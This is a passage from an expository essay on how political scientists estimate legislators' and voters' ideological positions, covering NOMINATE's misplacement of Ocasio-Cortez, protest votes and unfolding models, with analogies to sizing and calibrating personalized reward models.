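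The type of model does not seem to explain the result. Marble and Tyler note that when Salakhutdinov and Mnih applied similar methods to Netflix film ratings in 2008, overfitting did no harm until the model had more than 30 or even 60 dimensions. Marble and Tyler attribute the difference to the two parties, which package policies into two competing bundles, while the market for entertainment is much more fragmented. The comparison has limits, because 28 yes-or-no questions could not have supported 30 dimensions however varied the public's opinions were. But the simulations suggest that a survey of about this size could have revealed up to five strong axes.

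To measure constraint more precisely, Marble and Tyler divided the cells into ten groups and hid each group in turn, so that every answer was predicted once. They added three more datasets:

- a survey in which 225 sitting state legislators answered 31 policy questions anonymously;
- the National Political Awareness Test (NPAT), in which candidates for office state their positions;
- the 2012 Cooperative Congressional Election Survey (CCES), in which 54,068 members of the public said how they would vote on ten measures, most of which Congress had voted on.

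| Group | Accuracy with no positions | Accuracy with one axis | Share of baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109th Senate | about 70% | almost 90% | about two-thirds |
| State legislators | about 60% | about 83% | more than half |
| Candidates (NPAT) | over 65% | about 75% | under 30% |
| Public (CCES) | 63% | 71% | about 22% |
| Public (ANES) | 62% | 69% | about 18% |
| ANES respondents who call themselves ideological | 60% | 73% | about 33% |

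Candidates are the exception among politicians, because adding a second dimension improved the accuracy of predicting their answers by about 2 points. Marble and Tyler suspect that poor data explain this. Question wording varied between states and over time, so researchers had to merge similar questions, and 79 percent of the responses are missing. This case may be the most relevant to personalized reward models, whose data are also mostly missing. If sparse or inconsistent items can make politicians look unconstrained, they could do the same to users.

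Senators might also be easier to predict because their votes have consequences, because Congress votes on more ideological questions, or because senators are older, richer and better educated than most people. To test these explanations, Marble and Tyler compared senators and the public on the same measures. One axis raised accuracy from under 60 percent to almost 90 percent for senators, but only from 63 to 71 percent for the public. They then drew 500 CCES respondents who resembled senators in age, sex, party and education and had family incomes above $150,000. Accuracy for this group rose from 63 to 79 percent, so demographics explain only part of the gap. Legislators' answers to the anonymous survey, where they had no more incentive than anyone else to answer a particular way, were still far more predictable than the public's answers to the same questions.

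Constraint also varies within the public. One axis did more to explain the answers of older, richer, more educated and more politically knowledgeable people, and more to explain those of conservatives than liberals. Legislators vary too. *Unpredictable Voters in Ideal Point Estimation* (Lauderdale 2010) points out that the usual methods assume all legislators respond equally to the modeled dimensions, although local interests and personal quirks make some of them less predictable. A single figure for a population can therefore combine people the axis describes well with people it hardly describes.

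Marble and Tyler attribute most of the public's unexplained answers to idiosyncratic preferences. But their test cannot distinguish a stable personal conviction from a careless answer, because neither can be predicted from the person's other answers. Asking the same people again would help to tell the two apart. This matters for an AI system that adapts to its users, which should learn their convictions and ignore their careless answers.

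### Reasons to doubt a one-dimensional Congress

Other researchers have found more dimensions in Congress. Heckman and Snyder (1996), in *Linear Probability Models of the Demand for Attributes with an Empirical Application*, concluded that members vote on more than ideology and that issue-specific attributes matter a good deal. Marble and Tyler cite their work as suggesting as many as eight dimensions. This may be compatible with the finding of fewer dimensions, because a dimension can be real and statistically detectable while barely changing the share of votes that a model predicts correctly.

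The number of dimensions found also depends on how analysts group the votes. Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl (2016), in *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, examined voting from 1955 to 2008 by bill and by policy area, instead of combining all the votes in a Congress. They found that voting on most major bills had several dimensions, and that combining votes made the liberal-conservative axis look more dominant. Suppose a Congress considers 100 bills with six roll calls each, and on every bill two of the six divide members over something peculiar to that bill, such as which regions will receive the money. Each such dispute accounts for a third of the votes on its own bill but only two of the 600 votes in the whole Congress. The left-right division recurs on every bill, so it dominates the total. But a single bill offers few votes, which makes it easier to mistake chance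 patterns for dimensions unless some votes are held back for testing.

Predictive tests do not always favor the left-right axis either. In *Policy and the Structure of Roll Call Voting in the U.S. House*, De Marchi, Dorsey and Ensley used machine learning to sort bills by topic, then predicted final passage votes in the 111th to 113th Houses. Bill topics and congressional committees were important predictors, while members' ideology lacked predictive power. This appears to conflict with Marble and Tyler's Senate result, but the two tests use different information. When Marble and Tyler predict a hidden vote, their model has already been fitted to most other senators' votes on the same roll call, so the bill's topic would add little.

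Party polarization may also hide dimensions. In *Polarization and Ideology*, Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) simulated two-party legislatures of 101 members, with between 1 and 20 true dimensions. The parties' average positions differed on at most four of these dimensions, by up to 7 within-party standard deviations. Members voted on randomly generated proposals, and the researchers applied NOMINATE to 525 roll calls from each legislature. They measured fit by how much the model reduced errors compared with predicting that everybody votes with the majority. If the losing sides cast 60 votes in total and the model gets 15 votes wrong, the reduction is 75 percent. The last column of the table above reports a similar figure for hidden answers, while theirs is for the votes used to fit NOMINATE.

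Without polarization, one axis fitted the simulated votes well only when there were few true dimensions. Once the parties were 3 standard deviations apart, one axis typically fitted the simulated votes about as well as it fits real votes in the postwar Senate, even with 15 true dimensions, and adding more axes improved the fit little. A gap of 3 or 4 standard deviations is similar to the gap in the Senate of 1959–1961, perhaps the least polarized since the war. The single axis fitted noticeably worse when the parties differed on only one dimension.

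To see how this can happen, suppose there are 15 unrelated dimensions and the parties are 4 standard deviations apart on two of them. The distance between the party averages is then √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. Along the line that joins the averages, members' positions have a variance of 9, of which 8 comes from the gap between the parties. In each of the other 14 directions the variance is only 1. The party axis therefore stands out and no other single axis explains much, although the other 14 together contain more variation.

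Applying NOMINATE to each party separately removes the gap between them. In the simulations, this came close to recovering the true number of dimensions at any level of polarization. Aldrich and colleagues then applied the same method to the Senate of 1945–2010. When they analyzed all senators together, voting appeared increasingly one-dimensional. They found no such trend within the parties, and recent Senates may even have had slightly more dimensions. They think the record fits a many-dimensional Senate with growing polarization better than one that has become nearly one-dimensional, though they acknowledge that they did not test this formally.

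Their evidence has another possible explanation. Votes within a party could be hard to summarize because there are many shared axes, or because there are few axes and little constraint, as in Weston. Aldrich and colleagues recognize that their method could mislead if party supplied all the structure and the remaining variation were random. They consider this unlikely because senators' positions are fairly consistent over time, even within parties. A better test would be to hide some votes and predict them separately for each party, since chance patterns, unlike real axes, would not improve those predictions.

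Marble and Tyler's Senate test combined the parties, and their simulations drew everyone's position from one bell curve, so neither shows whether hidden votes would reveal many dimensions in a polarized chamber. Polarization is a less plausible explanation for their result on the public. It hides other axes by making one axis dominant, but in the ANES one axis removed only about 18 percent of the baseline's errors. Republicans and conservatives in the survey do show a trace of the same effect. One axis greatly improved predictions for these respondents when Marble and Tyler analyzed them with everyone else, but less when they were analyzed alone. The axis separated them from other people better than it distinguished among them.

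### Choosing the size of a value space

Developers make the same choice when they set the length of the user vector in a personalized reward model. They can use the same method: hide some of each user's comparisons, fit value spaces of several sizes and keep the size that best predicts the hidden choices. The number of dimensions found for senators, survey respondents or film viewers won't necessarily suit their users, because dimensionality depends on the questions people face as well as on the people. Average accuracy over all users may also conceal how an axis affects predictions for a few of them.

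Suppose an axis matters to 2 percent of users, and to them on only 20 percent of items. It might represent whether advice about food, money and family follows the rules of a minority religion. Without this axis, the model predicts these users' choices on those items with 50 percent accuracy, no better than a coin toss. With it, accuracy is 90 percent. If nothing else changes, average accuracy rises by

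0.02 × 0.20 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.0016,

or 0.16 percentage points. With 10,000 users making 100 choices each, that is 1,600 more correct predictions out of a million. But for the 200 users concerned, accuracy across all their choices rises by 8 points. This is about as much as the left-right axis added for the average respondent in the ANES and CCES.

A rule based on average accuracy may drop such an axis. Among 5,000 hidden choices, roughly the number in the ANES test, only about 20 would come from these users on these items. The axis would add about eight correct predictions, and random variation could easily hide a difference that small.

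Defenders of the rule can reply that unneeded axes fit noise and harm everyone. Each added axis gives every user another coordinate, which the model must estimate from the same few answers. For the 98 percent of users to whom the axis is irrelevant, any value other than zero is an error. If these errors lower accuracy on all other choices by more than about 0.16 points, the average falls. The minority can lose too, because a noisier user vector also affects the 80 percent of their choices that are unrelated to the axis. A loss of 10 points on those choices would cancel their gain. The ANES result supports this reply, since adding axes made predictions about the public worse.

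That evidence comes from models that estimate every person's position on every axis with the same prior. Developers could instead apply stronger shrinkage to rarely used axes, pulling a person's estimate further toward the population average when that person has given little data. If the average on such an axis is zero, most users would stay near zero, and only those whose answers gave clear evidence of a different position would move away. This might preserve much of the minority's benefit with less loss of accuracy for everybody else, though the political studies did not test it. Developers could also report held-out accuracy for separate groups of users. Measures of fit cannot determine how much accuracy the majority should give up for a minority's benefit, because that is a question of fairness.

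The congressional studies suggest also looking for structure within parts of the data. If most users fall into two large camps, such as people who want short answers and people who want thorough ones, that split could hide smaller divisions, as party does in the Senate. Combining requests for code, medical advice and poetry could also make preferences specific to one subject look negligible. Both are inferences from legislatures, and developers could check them by fitting each camp or subject separately. Each part would contain fewer choices, however, so developers would need to leave some out of the fit and test the model on them to distinguish a real axis from noise.

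## Why Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was scored as a moderate

A single axis can predict nearly every vote in a legislature and still misplace some members. When Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez entered the House of Representatives in January 2019, she supported the Green New Deal, reparations for slavery and the abolition of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, all positions of the Democratic Party's left wing. Yet after more than 150 roll calls, NOMINATE placed her to the right of most first-term Democrats. Jeff Lewis, a political scientist at UCLA, explained why on Voteview in June 2019.

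At that time, NOMINATE ranked Lauren Underwood, Rashida Tlaib and Ilhan Omar as the three most liberal newcomers. Within a month, the positions of Tlaib, Omar and Ayanna Pressley had moved toward that of Ocasio-Cortez, the fourth member of the group known as the Squad, while Underwood's had not changed. In *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates by NOMINATE?*, Lewis traced the shift to new votes on funding for the border crisis.

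Both posts keep their 2019 wording, but Voteview recalculates the tables. The second post, last regenerated on January 23, 2026, lists 58 newcomers with scores, from most to least liberal:

| Member | Rank | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sylvia Garcia | 1 | −0.771 |
| Lauren Underwood | 3 | −0.594 |
| Ayanna Pressley | 17 | −0.373 |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | 29 | −0.330 |
| Ilhan Omar | 33 | −0.296 |
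| Rashida Tlaib | 34 | −0.290 |
| Ben McAdams | 58 | −0.069 |

In an older Voteview table, Ocasio-Cortez ranks 41st, at −0.245. Members who served only one term, such as Donna Shalala, have the same score in both versions, so the changes probably come from later votes by members who stayed. Lewis expected the four to drift left as the House held more votes that separated progressives from other Democrats, and all four have moved slightly left.

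The problem extends beyond NOMINATE and beyond one Congress. *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress* (Fowler and Lewis, 2026) applies the standard quadratic model of Clinton and colleagues to the next House, when the Squad had six members. That model ranks them between 56th and 187th most liberal, while a version that allows for protest votes places all six among the seven most liberal members.

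### The votes that moved them

Lewis considers roll call 413, on passage of an emergency spending bill for the border, the most important of the votes behind the change. The four were the only Democrats to vote nay, and all but three Republicans also voted nay. NOMINATE gives a yea a probability of 100.0 percent at Underwood's position. It gives the four members' nays an average probability of only 18.9 percent, even at their more moderate positions.

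The post lists 13 roll calls on which the four voted together and their votes had an average probability below 40 percent. They voted nay on all 13, while Underwood voted yea each time. The least expected nays, at 7.5 percent, were on a resolution about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Several of the other roll calls were on spending bills, including those for defense and homeland security.

Ocasio-Cortez was also the only Democrat to vote nay on roll call 48, another spending bill, for which only ten Republicans voted yea. Her nay vote has a probability of 0.3 percent at her current estimated position.

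Lewis describes such defections as protest votes, in which legislators vote against a proposal they prefer to the status quo, for instance because it does not go far enough. *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) cites members' public explanations. In February 2019, Republicans opposed a bill to prevent another government shutdown because it lacked money for a border wall, while left-wing Democrats opposed it because it did not cut funding for border detention enough. On a later spending bill, Republicans complained about military cuts and too much domestic spending, while Tlaib complained that the military was getting too much.

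A roll call records members' votes without their reasons. In a model with a monotone response function, a nay that is common on the right is therefore evidence that any member who casts it is farther right.

### Why five votes outweigh a hundred

A small example shows why a few defections matter so much. Suppose a Democrat has cast 105 votes, and that the probability of voting with the Republicans on a roll call with cutpoint c is

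1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − c))),

where x is the member's position and lower numbers are farther left. On 100 party-line votes, with cutpoints at 0, the member votes with the Democrats. On five others, with cutpoints at −0.3, the member defects and votes with the Republicans.

Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the likelihood, because the contributions of separate votes then add up. The closer the log-likelihood is to zero, the better the position accounts for the record. Compare a member at −1.0, the far left, with one at −0.4:

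| | At −1.0 | At −0.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each party-line vote | 0.99995 | 0.98 | |
| Log-likelihood of all 100 | −0.005 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Probability of each defection | 0.0009 | 0.27 | |
| Log-likelihood of all 5 | −35.0 | −6.6 | +28.4 |

Moving the member from −1.0 to −0.4 lowers the log-likelihood of the party-line votes by about 1.8 and raises that of the defections by about 28.4. The net gain of 26.6 makes the full record more than 300 billion times as probable at −0.4 as at −1.0. The record is most probable at about −0.35. Even one defection would move the estimate to −0.48.

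The party-line votes show that the member is not a Republican, but they hardly help to choose between −1.0 and −0.4, because a far-left Democrat and a moderate one would both almost certainly have cast them. A defection is nearly impossible at −1.0 but only unlikely at −0.4, so it favors the moderate position. In general, a few surprising choices can outweigh many expected ones if the expected ones fit an extreme position and a moderate position about equally well.

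Lewis found this pattern in the real votes. On most roll calls where Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Tlaib and Underwood all voted the same way, NOMINATE predicts Ocasio-Cortez's vote well even from her moderate position, so those votes give little reason to move her left. The votes she cast alone give a strong reason to move her right.

Members who protest alone are also more likely to be misplaced than those who protest in a large group. When many left-wing Democrats join the Republicans against the rest of their party, the vote no longer appears to divide liberals from conservatives, so NOMINATE gives it a lower discrimination and it has less effect on anyone's position. In the example, if the slope on the five defections were 1 instead of 10, the gain from moving to −0.4 would fall from 28.4 units to 1.8, about the same as the loss from the move. When only one member defects, the votes of more than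 400 colleagues keep the discrimination high, so the model accounts for the discrepancy by moving the defector.

The same reasoning often gives the right answer. Lewis notes that NOMINATE correctly identifies Senator Susan Collins as a moderate Republican from her lone defections. Fowler and Lewis give the example of Jared Golden, the only Democrat to vote against a bill expanding background checks for gun purchases. His other votes also suggest a position near the Republicans. A rule that ignored lone defections would misplace real moderates.

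Votes that divide the left from the party's moderates would help correct the error. Suppose the member in the example also sides with the left on some roll calls with cutpoints at −0.7. Each of these votes favors −1.0 over −0.4 by 3 units, so nine would reverse the comparison. The best position would then be about −0.69, because the five defections still count against any position farther left. But the majority party's leaders largely decide what comes to the floor, and they have little reason to schedule votes that split their own members. Lewis says the House had held few such votes by June 2019.

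The problem is less severe in NOMINATE than in this example because NOMINATE's utility curve is almost flat far from the ideal point, so an extreme member's defection is less surprising. Fowler and Lewis found that allowing for protest votes changed NOMINATE scores less than it changed scores from the quadratic model. Even so, a member in NOMINATE always has at least an even chance of voting for the nearer outcome. The 100.0 percent probability for Underwood on roll call 413 shows that the curve was not flat enough at her position to make a protest vote plausible.

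### Why the margin of error stays narrow

A member's estimated position generally does not have a large standard error, even when the member's record is this strange. The standard error depends on how steeply the likelihood falls on either side of its peak. In the example it is about 0.05, which gives a 95 percent interval from −0.44 to −0.25. The far-left position of −1.0 is 13 standard errors from the estimate.

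That interval shows how precisely the votes determine the position if the response function is correct. It doesn't account for the possibility that the function has the wrong shape. Ten times as many votes, in the same proportions, would leave the estimate at −0.35 but reduce the standard error to less than 0.02, so the analyst would be more confident in the same wrong answer.

More votes did not correct Ocasio-Cortez's score during her first term. In the 2020 draft of *Ends Against the Middle*, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery reported that after more than 540 votes NOMINATE placed her at the 86th percentile of her party, counting from the left. In the published version, written after the Congress had ended, NOMINATE placed her at the 90th, just to the left of the median member of the whole House.

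Lewis's map of the likelihood for Ocasio-Cortez's votes is a partial warning about her estimated position. The likelihood falls quickly to the right of that position and more slowly to the left, along the edge of the space. The example is similarly lopsided, since moving the member 0.25 to the right of the best position worsens the fit by about 25 units and moving the same distance left worsens it by about 7. The data are stronger evidence against a more conservative position than against a more liberal one. A single standard error doesn't show this difference because it treats both directions alike.

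Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. In the example, a model that places the member at −1.0 predicts all 100 party-line votes correctly and all five defections incorrectly. A model that places the member at −0.35 still gives each defection a probability of only 0.39, so it makes the same five mistakes. Both models are 95 percent accurate. The errors are even harder to notice across a whole chamber because protest votes are rare. Fowler and Lewis estimate that they made up fewer than 1 in 500 House votes between 1887 and 2022.

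Analysts can look instead for individual votes with very low probabilities, as Lewis did. But fitting the model has already moved the estimate to make those votes less surprising. In the example, a defection with a probability of 0.0009 at −1.0 has a probability of 0.39 at the fitted position, and an analyst who sees only the second number might not think the vote odd. It helps to calculate the vote's probability at the position that the member's speeches and platform suggest. This requires evidence from outside the roll calls, which analysts have for members of Congress because members explain themselves in public.

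### Republicans and British rebels

Similar cases occur among Republicans. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery cite Andy Biggs, who opposed the 2017 Republican bill to replace the Affordable Care Act because it fell short of full repeal, and so voted with every Democrat. Fowler and Lewis describe the 15 ballots it took to elect a Speaker at the start of the 118th Congress. A group of conservative Republicans repeatedly voted against their party's nominee, Kevin McCarthy, though they presumably did not prefer the Democrat. If analysts code each ballot as for or against McCarthy, a vote against him counts as liberal, and the model places the rebels closer to mainstream Republicans than it should.

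Political scientists had met the problem in Britain more than a decade before the Squad entered Congress. Spirling and McLean (2006), in *UK OC OK?*, applied Optimal Classification to the modern House of Commons. This method assumes no particular utility curve and finds only the order of members and the cutpoints that misclassify the fewest votes. The resulting order was misleading. Cowley, in *The Professor Will See You Now*, recalls that it made Giles Radice the most left-wing Labour MP and Bernie Grant the most right-wing. Radice was a loyal supporter of Tony Blair's government, and Grant was well to the left of it.

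Spirling and Quinn (2009), in *Identifying Intra-Party Voting Blocs in the UK House of Commons*, compared three methods on the votes of Labour and Conservative MPs from 1997 to 2001. Jeremy Corbyn was the most rebellious Labour MP of that parliament and Dennis Skinner the tenth most rebellious, both from the party's left. In the results for five well-known members, higher numbers are farther right:

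| MP | Political position | Optimal Classification (rank) | NOMINATE | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Corbyn | Labour left, rebel | 419 | −0.56 | −0.12 |
| Dennis Skinner | Labour left, rebel | 399 | −0.60 | −0.13 |
| John Prescott | Labour, deputy leader | 304 | −0.85 | −0.14 |
| Giles Radice | Labour, loyalist | 8.5 | −0.90 | −0.14 |
| William Hague | Conservative leader | 535.5 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

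All three methods put Corbyn and Skinner between the Labour loyalists and the Conservatives. Spirling and Quinn point out that rotating or stretching the map afterward would not solve this. The utility curve is not the main cause, since Optimal Classification fails too. All three methods assume that members who vote together have similar preferences on the axis.

Westminster politics violates this premise more often than Congress does. Party leaders tell their MPs how to vote on about 99 percent of divisions (roll calls), and the opposition usually votes against whatever the government proposes, so most divisions show only which side an MP is on. Labour MPs' votes differ from one another almost only when some of them rebel, and a Labour rebel necessarily votes with the Conservatives. The estimated order within the party therefore mostly reflects loyalty, and if left-wing Labour MPs rebel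 most, they are placed farthest to the right in their party.

A rebel who wants a bill to fail is voting sincerely, so the vote is not a protest in the strict sense. Slapin, Kirkland and colleagues (2017), in *Ideology, Grandstanding, and Strategic Party Disloyalty in British Parliament*, distinguish this kind of rebel, such as a left-wing Labour MP faced with a Labour government's cut to unemployment benefits, from an MP who supports a bill but wants it to go further. When the rebel is sincere, the misleading votes may come from Conservatives who would welcome the cut but oppose the government anyway. With either kind of rebel, the left-wing MP and the Conservatives cast the same vote for different reasons. The four Democrats in roll call 413 may also have voted sincerely, because they may have thought the border bill worse than no bill at all.

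Slapin and colleagues also found that ideologically extreme MPs rebel more when their own party governs. Philip Hollobone, on the Conservative right, voted against his party in 4.3 percent of divisions while it was in opposition and in 19.9 percent during David Cameron's first term as prime minister. He said some core conservative measures did not go far enough. A standard model would probably move such an MP toward the center when his party took office, even if his views stayed the same.

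### Users who want an output to go further

A personalized reward model could misread a user in the same way, although this is an inference from legislatures and has not been shown for reward models. Suppose a writing assistant makes moderate changes to a draft and the user gives it a thumbs-down. The user wanted a complete rewrite, but most people who reject moderate edits want lighter ones. If the model assumes that the more a user prefers light editing, the more likely they are to reject moderate edits, it will move this user's vector toward lighter editing. The assistant will then change the next draft even less.

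The problem applies most directly when people rate one output at a time. A thumbs-down does not specify an alternative, so it can mean "too much" or "too little". A choice between two outputs is less ambiguous, because a user who wants a rewrite can pick a moderate edit over a light one. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery observe that monotone models suit people who only compare the two options, and that problems arise when people respond to something else. For example, a user who wants a rewrite might still choose the light edit because a half-finished rewrite seems worse than none, or to show annoyance.

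As in the House, the error would be greatest for a user with few allies. If many users rejected moderate edits for being too timid, a rejection would be weak evidence of which direction a person prefers, and the trained model would hardly adjust anyone's vector in response. But if only one user in a thousand did so, the model would interpret that user's rejections the same way as the majority's. Shrinkage would limit the error from a single rating, but repeated ratings of the same kind would overcome it.

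Unlike analysts of Congress, developers can choose the next item. They could offer the user a complete rewrite alongside the moderate edit, which would distinguish between the two explanations, much as a vote dividing progressives from moderates would have done for Ocasio-Cortez. The assistant could also ask whether the edit went too far or not far enough.

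## Three ways to model votes that do not fit

Protest votes pulled Ocasio-Cortez toward the center because the standard model had no other way to account for them. Political scientists have since tried three alternatives. Unfolding models change the response function so that members at both extremes can vote nay on the same proposal. A protest mixture gives each member their own rate of voting nay on proposals they prefer to the status quo. Sparse-shift models keep the standard response function but make exceptions for a small number of individual votes. All three move the Squad to the left end of the House, but they explain surprising nays differently and so can place less famous members in different positions.

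### Agreeing and disagreeing from two sides

Unfolding models began in psychology with work by Coombs, which Duck-Mayr and Montgomery date to 1950. The version they brought to political science, the graded unfolding model, dates from 2000. It suits survey statements that people can reject for opposite reasons. For example, people who reject a statement that they are fine with current enforcement of the immigration laws may want either a stronger border or far fewer deportations.

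The model therefore starts with four hypothetical answers. A person well to the left of the statement disagrees "from below", and one slightly to its left agrees from below. On the other side, a person slightly to the right agrees "from above", and one well to the right disagrees from above. Let u be the person's position minus the statement's, b the discrimination, and t roughly the distance at which agreement gives way to disagreement. Each answer has a weight, and its probability is that weight divided by the sum of all four. With b = 2 and t = 1, the probabilities at three positions are:

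| Hypothetical answer | Weight | u = −2 | u = 0 | u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree from below | 1 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Agree from below | e^(b(u + t)) | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Agree from above | e^(b(2u + t)) | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Disagree from above | e^(3bu) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| **Agree, from either side** | | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

An analyst sees only whether the person agreed, so the last step adds the two kinds of agreement together, reducing the four hypothetical answers to the two that people can give. The resulting curve peaks at the statement's position and falls on both sides. In a legislature, a yea counts as agreement.

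The model has only one more parameter per item than the standard one, and it can still represent an ordinary party-line vote. If the peak lies beyond every member of the chamber, the curve rises or falls steadily across them. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated 100 people answering 400 items under the standard model and then fitted both models. The two sets of estimated positions correlated at 0.999, so the extra flexibility made almost no difference on data that did not require it.

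It does make estimation harder, because a nay can now be evidence of two opposite positions. Suppose a member votes nay on three roll calls like the one in the table. The probability of that record is 0.68 at −2, 0.002 at 0 and 0.68 at 2. Only the member's other votes can show which end is right, though one party-line vote may be enough. But an algorithm that improves its estimate in small steps may start on the wrong side and stay there, because reaching the other side would mean passing through positions where the likelihood is much lower.

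Duck-Mayr and Montgomery therefore run several searches in parallel at different temperatures. The "cold" search, at normal temperature, accepts a move that makes the record a thousand times less probable about once in 1,000 tries. A "hot" search raises that acceptance probability to a power below one. With a power of 0.2, it accepts the same move about one time in four, so it easily crosses regions of low probability. Searches at neighboring temperatures sometimes swap positions, which lets the cold search continue from places the hot ones have reached. Only the cold search supplies the final estimates.

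### What the graded unfolding model found

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery applied the unfolding model to the 203 non-unanimous Supreme Court cases between Elena Kagan's arrival and Antonin Scalia's death. In *Comptroller of the Treasury of Maryland v. Wynne*, a centrist majority struck down a Maryland tax under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine. Scalia and Thomas dissented because they thought the doctrine did not exist. Ginsburg, joined by Kagan, accepted the doctrine but thought the majority applied it too strictly. The standard model fits a nearly flat line to this case, as if the votes had nothing to do with ideology. The unfolding model fits a curve that peaks in the middle, so the votes help place the justices on the ideological scale.

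Fit improved modestly overall and more in the 45 cases with more than one written dissent, where the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual vote fell from 0.095 to 0.087. The two models produced much the same curve for *Arizona v. United States*, a case with a clear left-right split.

The data for the 116th House covered 438 members and 846 roll calls. The unfolding model placed Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley and Tlaib as the most liberal members. It also moved Pramila Jayapal, Peter DeFazio and Ro Khanna, all members of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, from the middle of the Democratic Party to the far left. Among Republicans, the estimates changed most for Thomas Massie and Chip Roy, conservatives who often vote against their own party. Nearly 17 percent of the roll calls had non-monotone response functions. Across the 110th through 116th Congresses, that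 share ranged from about one in ten to one in three.

Predictive accuracy gave hardly any reason to prefer the new scores. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery report in their *Online Appendix* (2021) that the standard model and the unfolding model each classified 96 percent of the votes in the 116th House correctly. Optimal Classification, the method that had put Jeremy Corbyn to the right of Labour loyalists in Britain, did slightly better than both.

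### A nay for something more extreme

The graded unfolding model describes a curve but does not explain what a member who votes nay is choosing. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (Lei and Rodríguez, 2024) explains this by giving each roll call three positions instead of two. The yea position lies between two nay positions. One nay position is the status quo, and the other is a more extreme policy that some members would prefer to the proposal. A member votes yea only if they prefer the proposal to both.

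Put the status quo at 0, a Democratic bill at −1 and the more extreme policy at −3, with quadratic utility. Let A be the bill's advantage over the status quo for a given member and B its advantage over the extreme policy. With one convenient choice of random shocks,

P(yea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−A) + e^(−B)).

A Republican at 1 votes yea with probability 0.05, because the status quo is closer than the bill. A Democrat at −1.5 votes yea with probability 0.79. For a Democrat at −3, the bill gives 5 more units of utility than the status quo but 4 fewer than the extreme policy, so the probability of a yea is 0.02. If the extreme policy is so far away that no member would want it, the last term vanishes and the model reduces to the standard one.

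Lei and Rodríguez mainly use normally distributed shocks, which make this a probit unfolding model. *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data* (2024) develops the logit alternative. Lei and Rodríguez compared the probit version with the standard model and the graded unfolding model on every House from 1987 to 2022, using a measure that rewards fit and penalizes complexity. The probit version scored better than the standard model in every House and better than the graded unfolding model in all but three, where the differences were very small.

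At the start of the 116th House, most Democrats and three Republicans supported the new House rules, while most Republicans and three Democrats opposed them. Lei and Rodriguez (2023) point out in the preprint of the same paper that the Republican defectors were moderates, whereas the Democratic ones included Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna. The model is meant to capture votes like this one, which fit a curve that is high in the middle and low at both ends but cannot fit a monotone curve.

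The preprint also shows that unfolding can make the opposite mistake from the standard model's, confusing centrists with extremists. In the 107th House, the graded unfolding model ranked seven Democrats, including Rick Larsen and Collin Peterson, as more liberal than the probit version did. Six of the seven belonged to the centrist New Democrats or Blue Dogs. When a model allows legislators at both ends of the scale to vote nay, a moderate who often breaks with the party may look like an extremist. Lei and Rodriguez say that both unfolding models sometimes make this mistake, though the graded one does so much more often.

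### A personal rate of protest

An unfolding model gives any two members at the same position the same probability of voting yea. Fowler and Lewis object that equally liberal members may differ in their taste for protest. Barbara Lee and Ocasio-Cortez both have very liberal records, but only Ocasio-Cortez has cast many protest votes. An unfolding model would have to place them at different positions to explain that difference.

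Their alternative adds a protest rate, r, for each member of the majority party. It matters only on roll calls where at least 90 percent of that party votes yea. On every other vote, and for every member of the minority party, the standard model applies:

P(yea) = L(b(x − c)), where L(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

and c is the cutpoint. On a vote that is open to protest,

P(yea) = (1 − r) × L(b(x − c))

P(nay) = r + (1 − r) × (1 − L(b(x − c))).

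With probability r, the member votes nay in protest regardless of the bill, and otherwise votes yea or nay according to their position.

The Democrat in the earlier example cast 100 party-line votes, defected on five roll calls with cutpoints at −0.3, and sided with the left on nine roll calls with cutpoints at −0.7. The standard model places this member at about −0.69. If the party-line votes and the defections all came on bills that at least 90 percent of the party supported, and r is set at 0.05, the probability that a member at −1.0 defects on one of the five roll calls rises from 0.0009 to 0.051. The full record then becomes more than 100 times as probable for a member at −1.0 as for one at −0.69.

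This result depends on the nine votes with the left. Without them, a moderate position of −0.35 and no protests would explain the remaining 105 votes more than 100,000 times better than −1.0 with a protest rate of 0.05. A protest rate makes an extreme position possible, but the evidence that the member is extreme has to come from other votes, here those on roll calls that split the party and so are not open to protest.

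Nobody knows which nays were protests, so Fowler and Lewis estimate the rates and the positions in a loop. They use the current estimates to calculate the probability that each eligible nay was a protest, which is r divided by P(nay). For a defection by the member at −1.0, this is 0.05/0.051, or about 0.98. They then refit the standard model, weighting every vote by the probability that it was not a protest, so this defection would count for about a fiftieth of a normal vote. The average of a member's protest probabilities becomes the new r, and the loop repeats until the estimates converge.

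The same calculation keeps the model from discounting the votes of real moderates much. If a centrist Democrat's position already makes a nay 60 percent likely and the protest rate is 0.05, the nay has only an 8 percent chance of being a protest, so it keeps nearly all its weight. The model therefore still treats Jared Golden's lone vote against background checks as a conservative vote.

### Protest votes since 1887

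The protest model's seven most liberal members of the 117th House are the six members of the Squad and Jesús "Chuy" García, who ranks sixth. The standard model had ranked García, too, as much less liberal. Most other members hardly moved.

In the 118th House, the standard model already placed the Republicans who had refused to support Kevin McCarthy for Speaker among the more conservative members of their party, and the corrected scores moved them farther right. The protest model made this correction from their otherwise conservative records and the near unity of the opposing party, without information about why they refused.

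Fowler and Lewis estimated the model separately for each Congress from 1887 to 2022. A protest was possible on 27.4 percent of roll calls, and those roll calls averaged about three protests from a majority party of roughly 250 members. Protests were most common from 1933 to 1944, well before the Squad. They usually had little effect on the scores because they were either too rare or not concentrated among extreme members.

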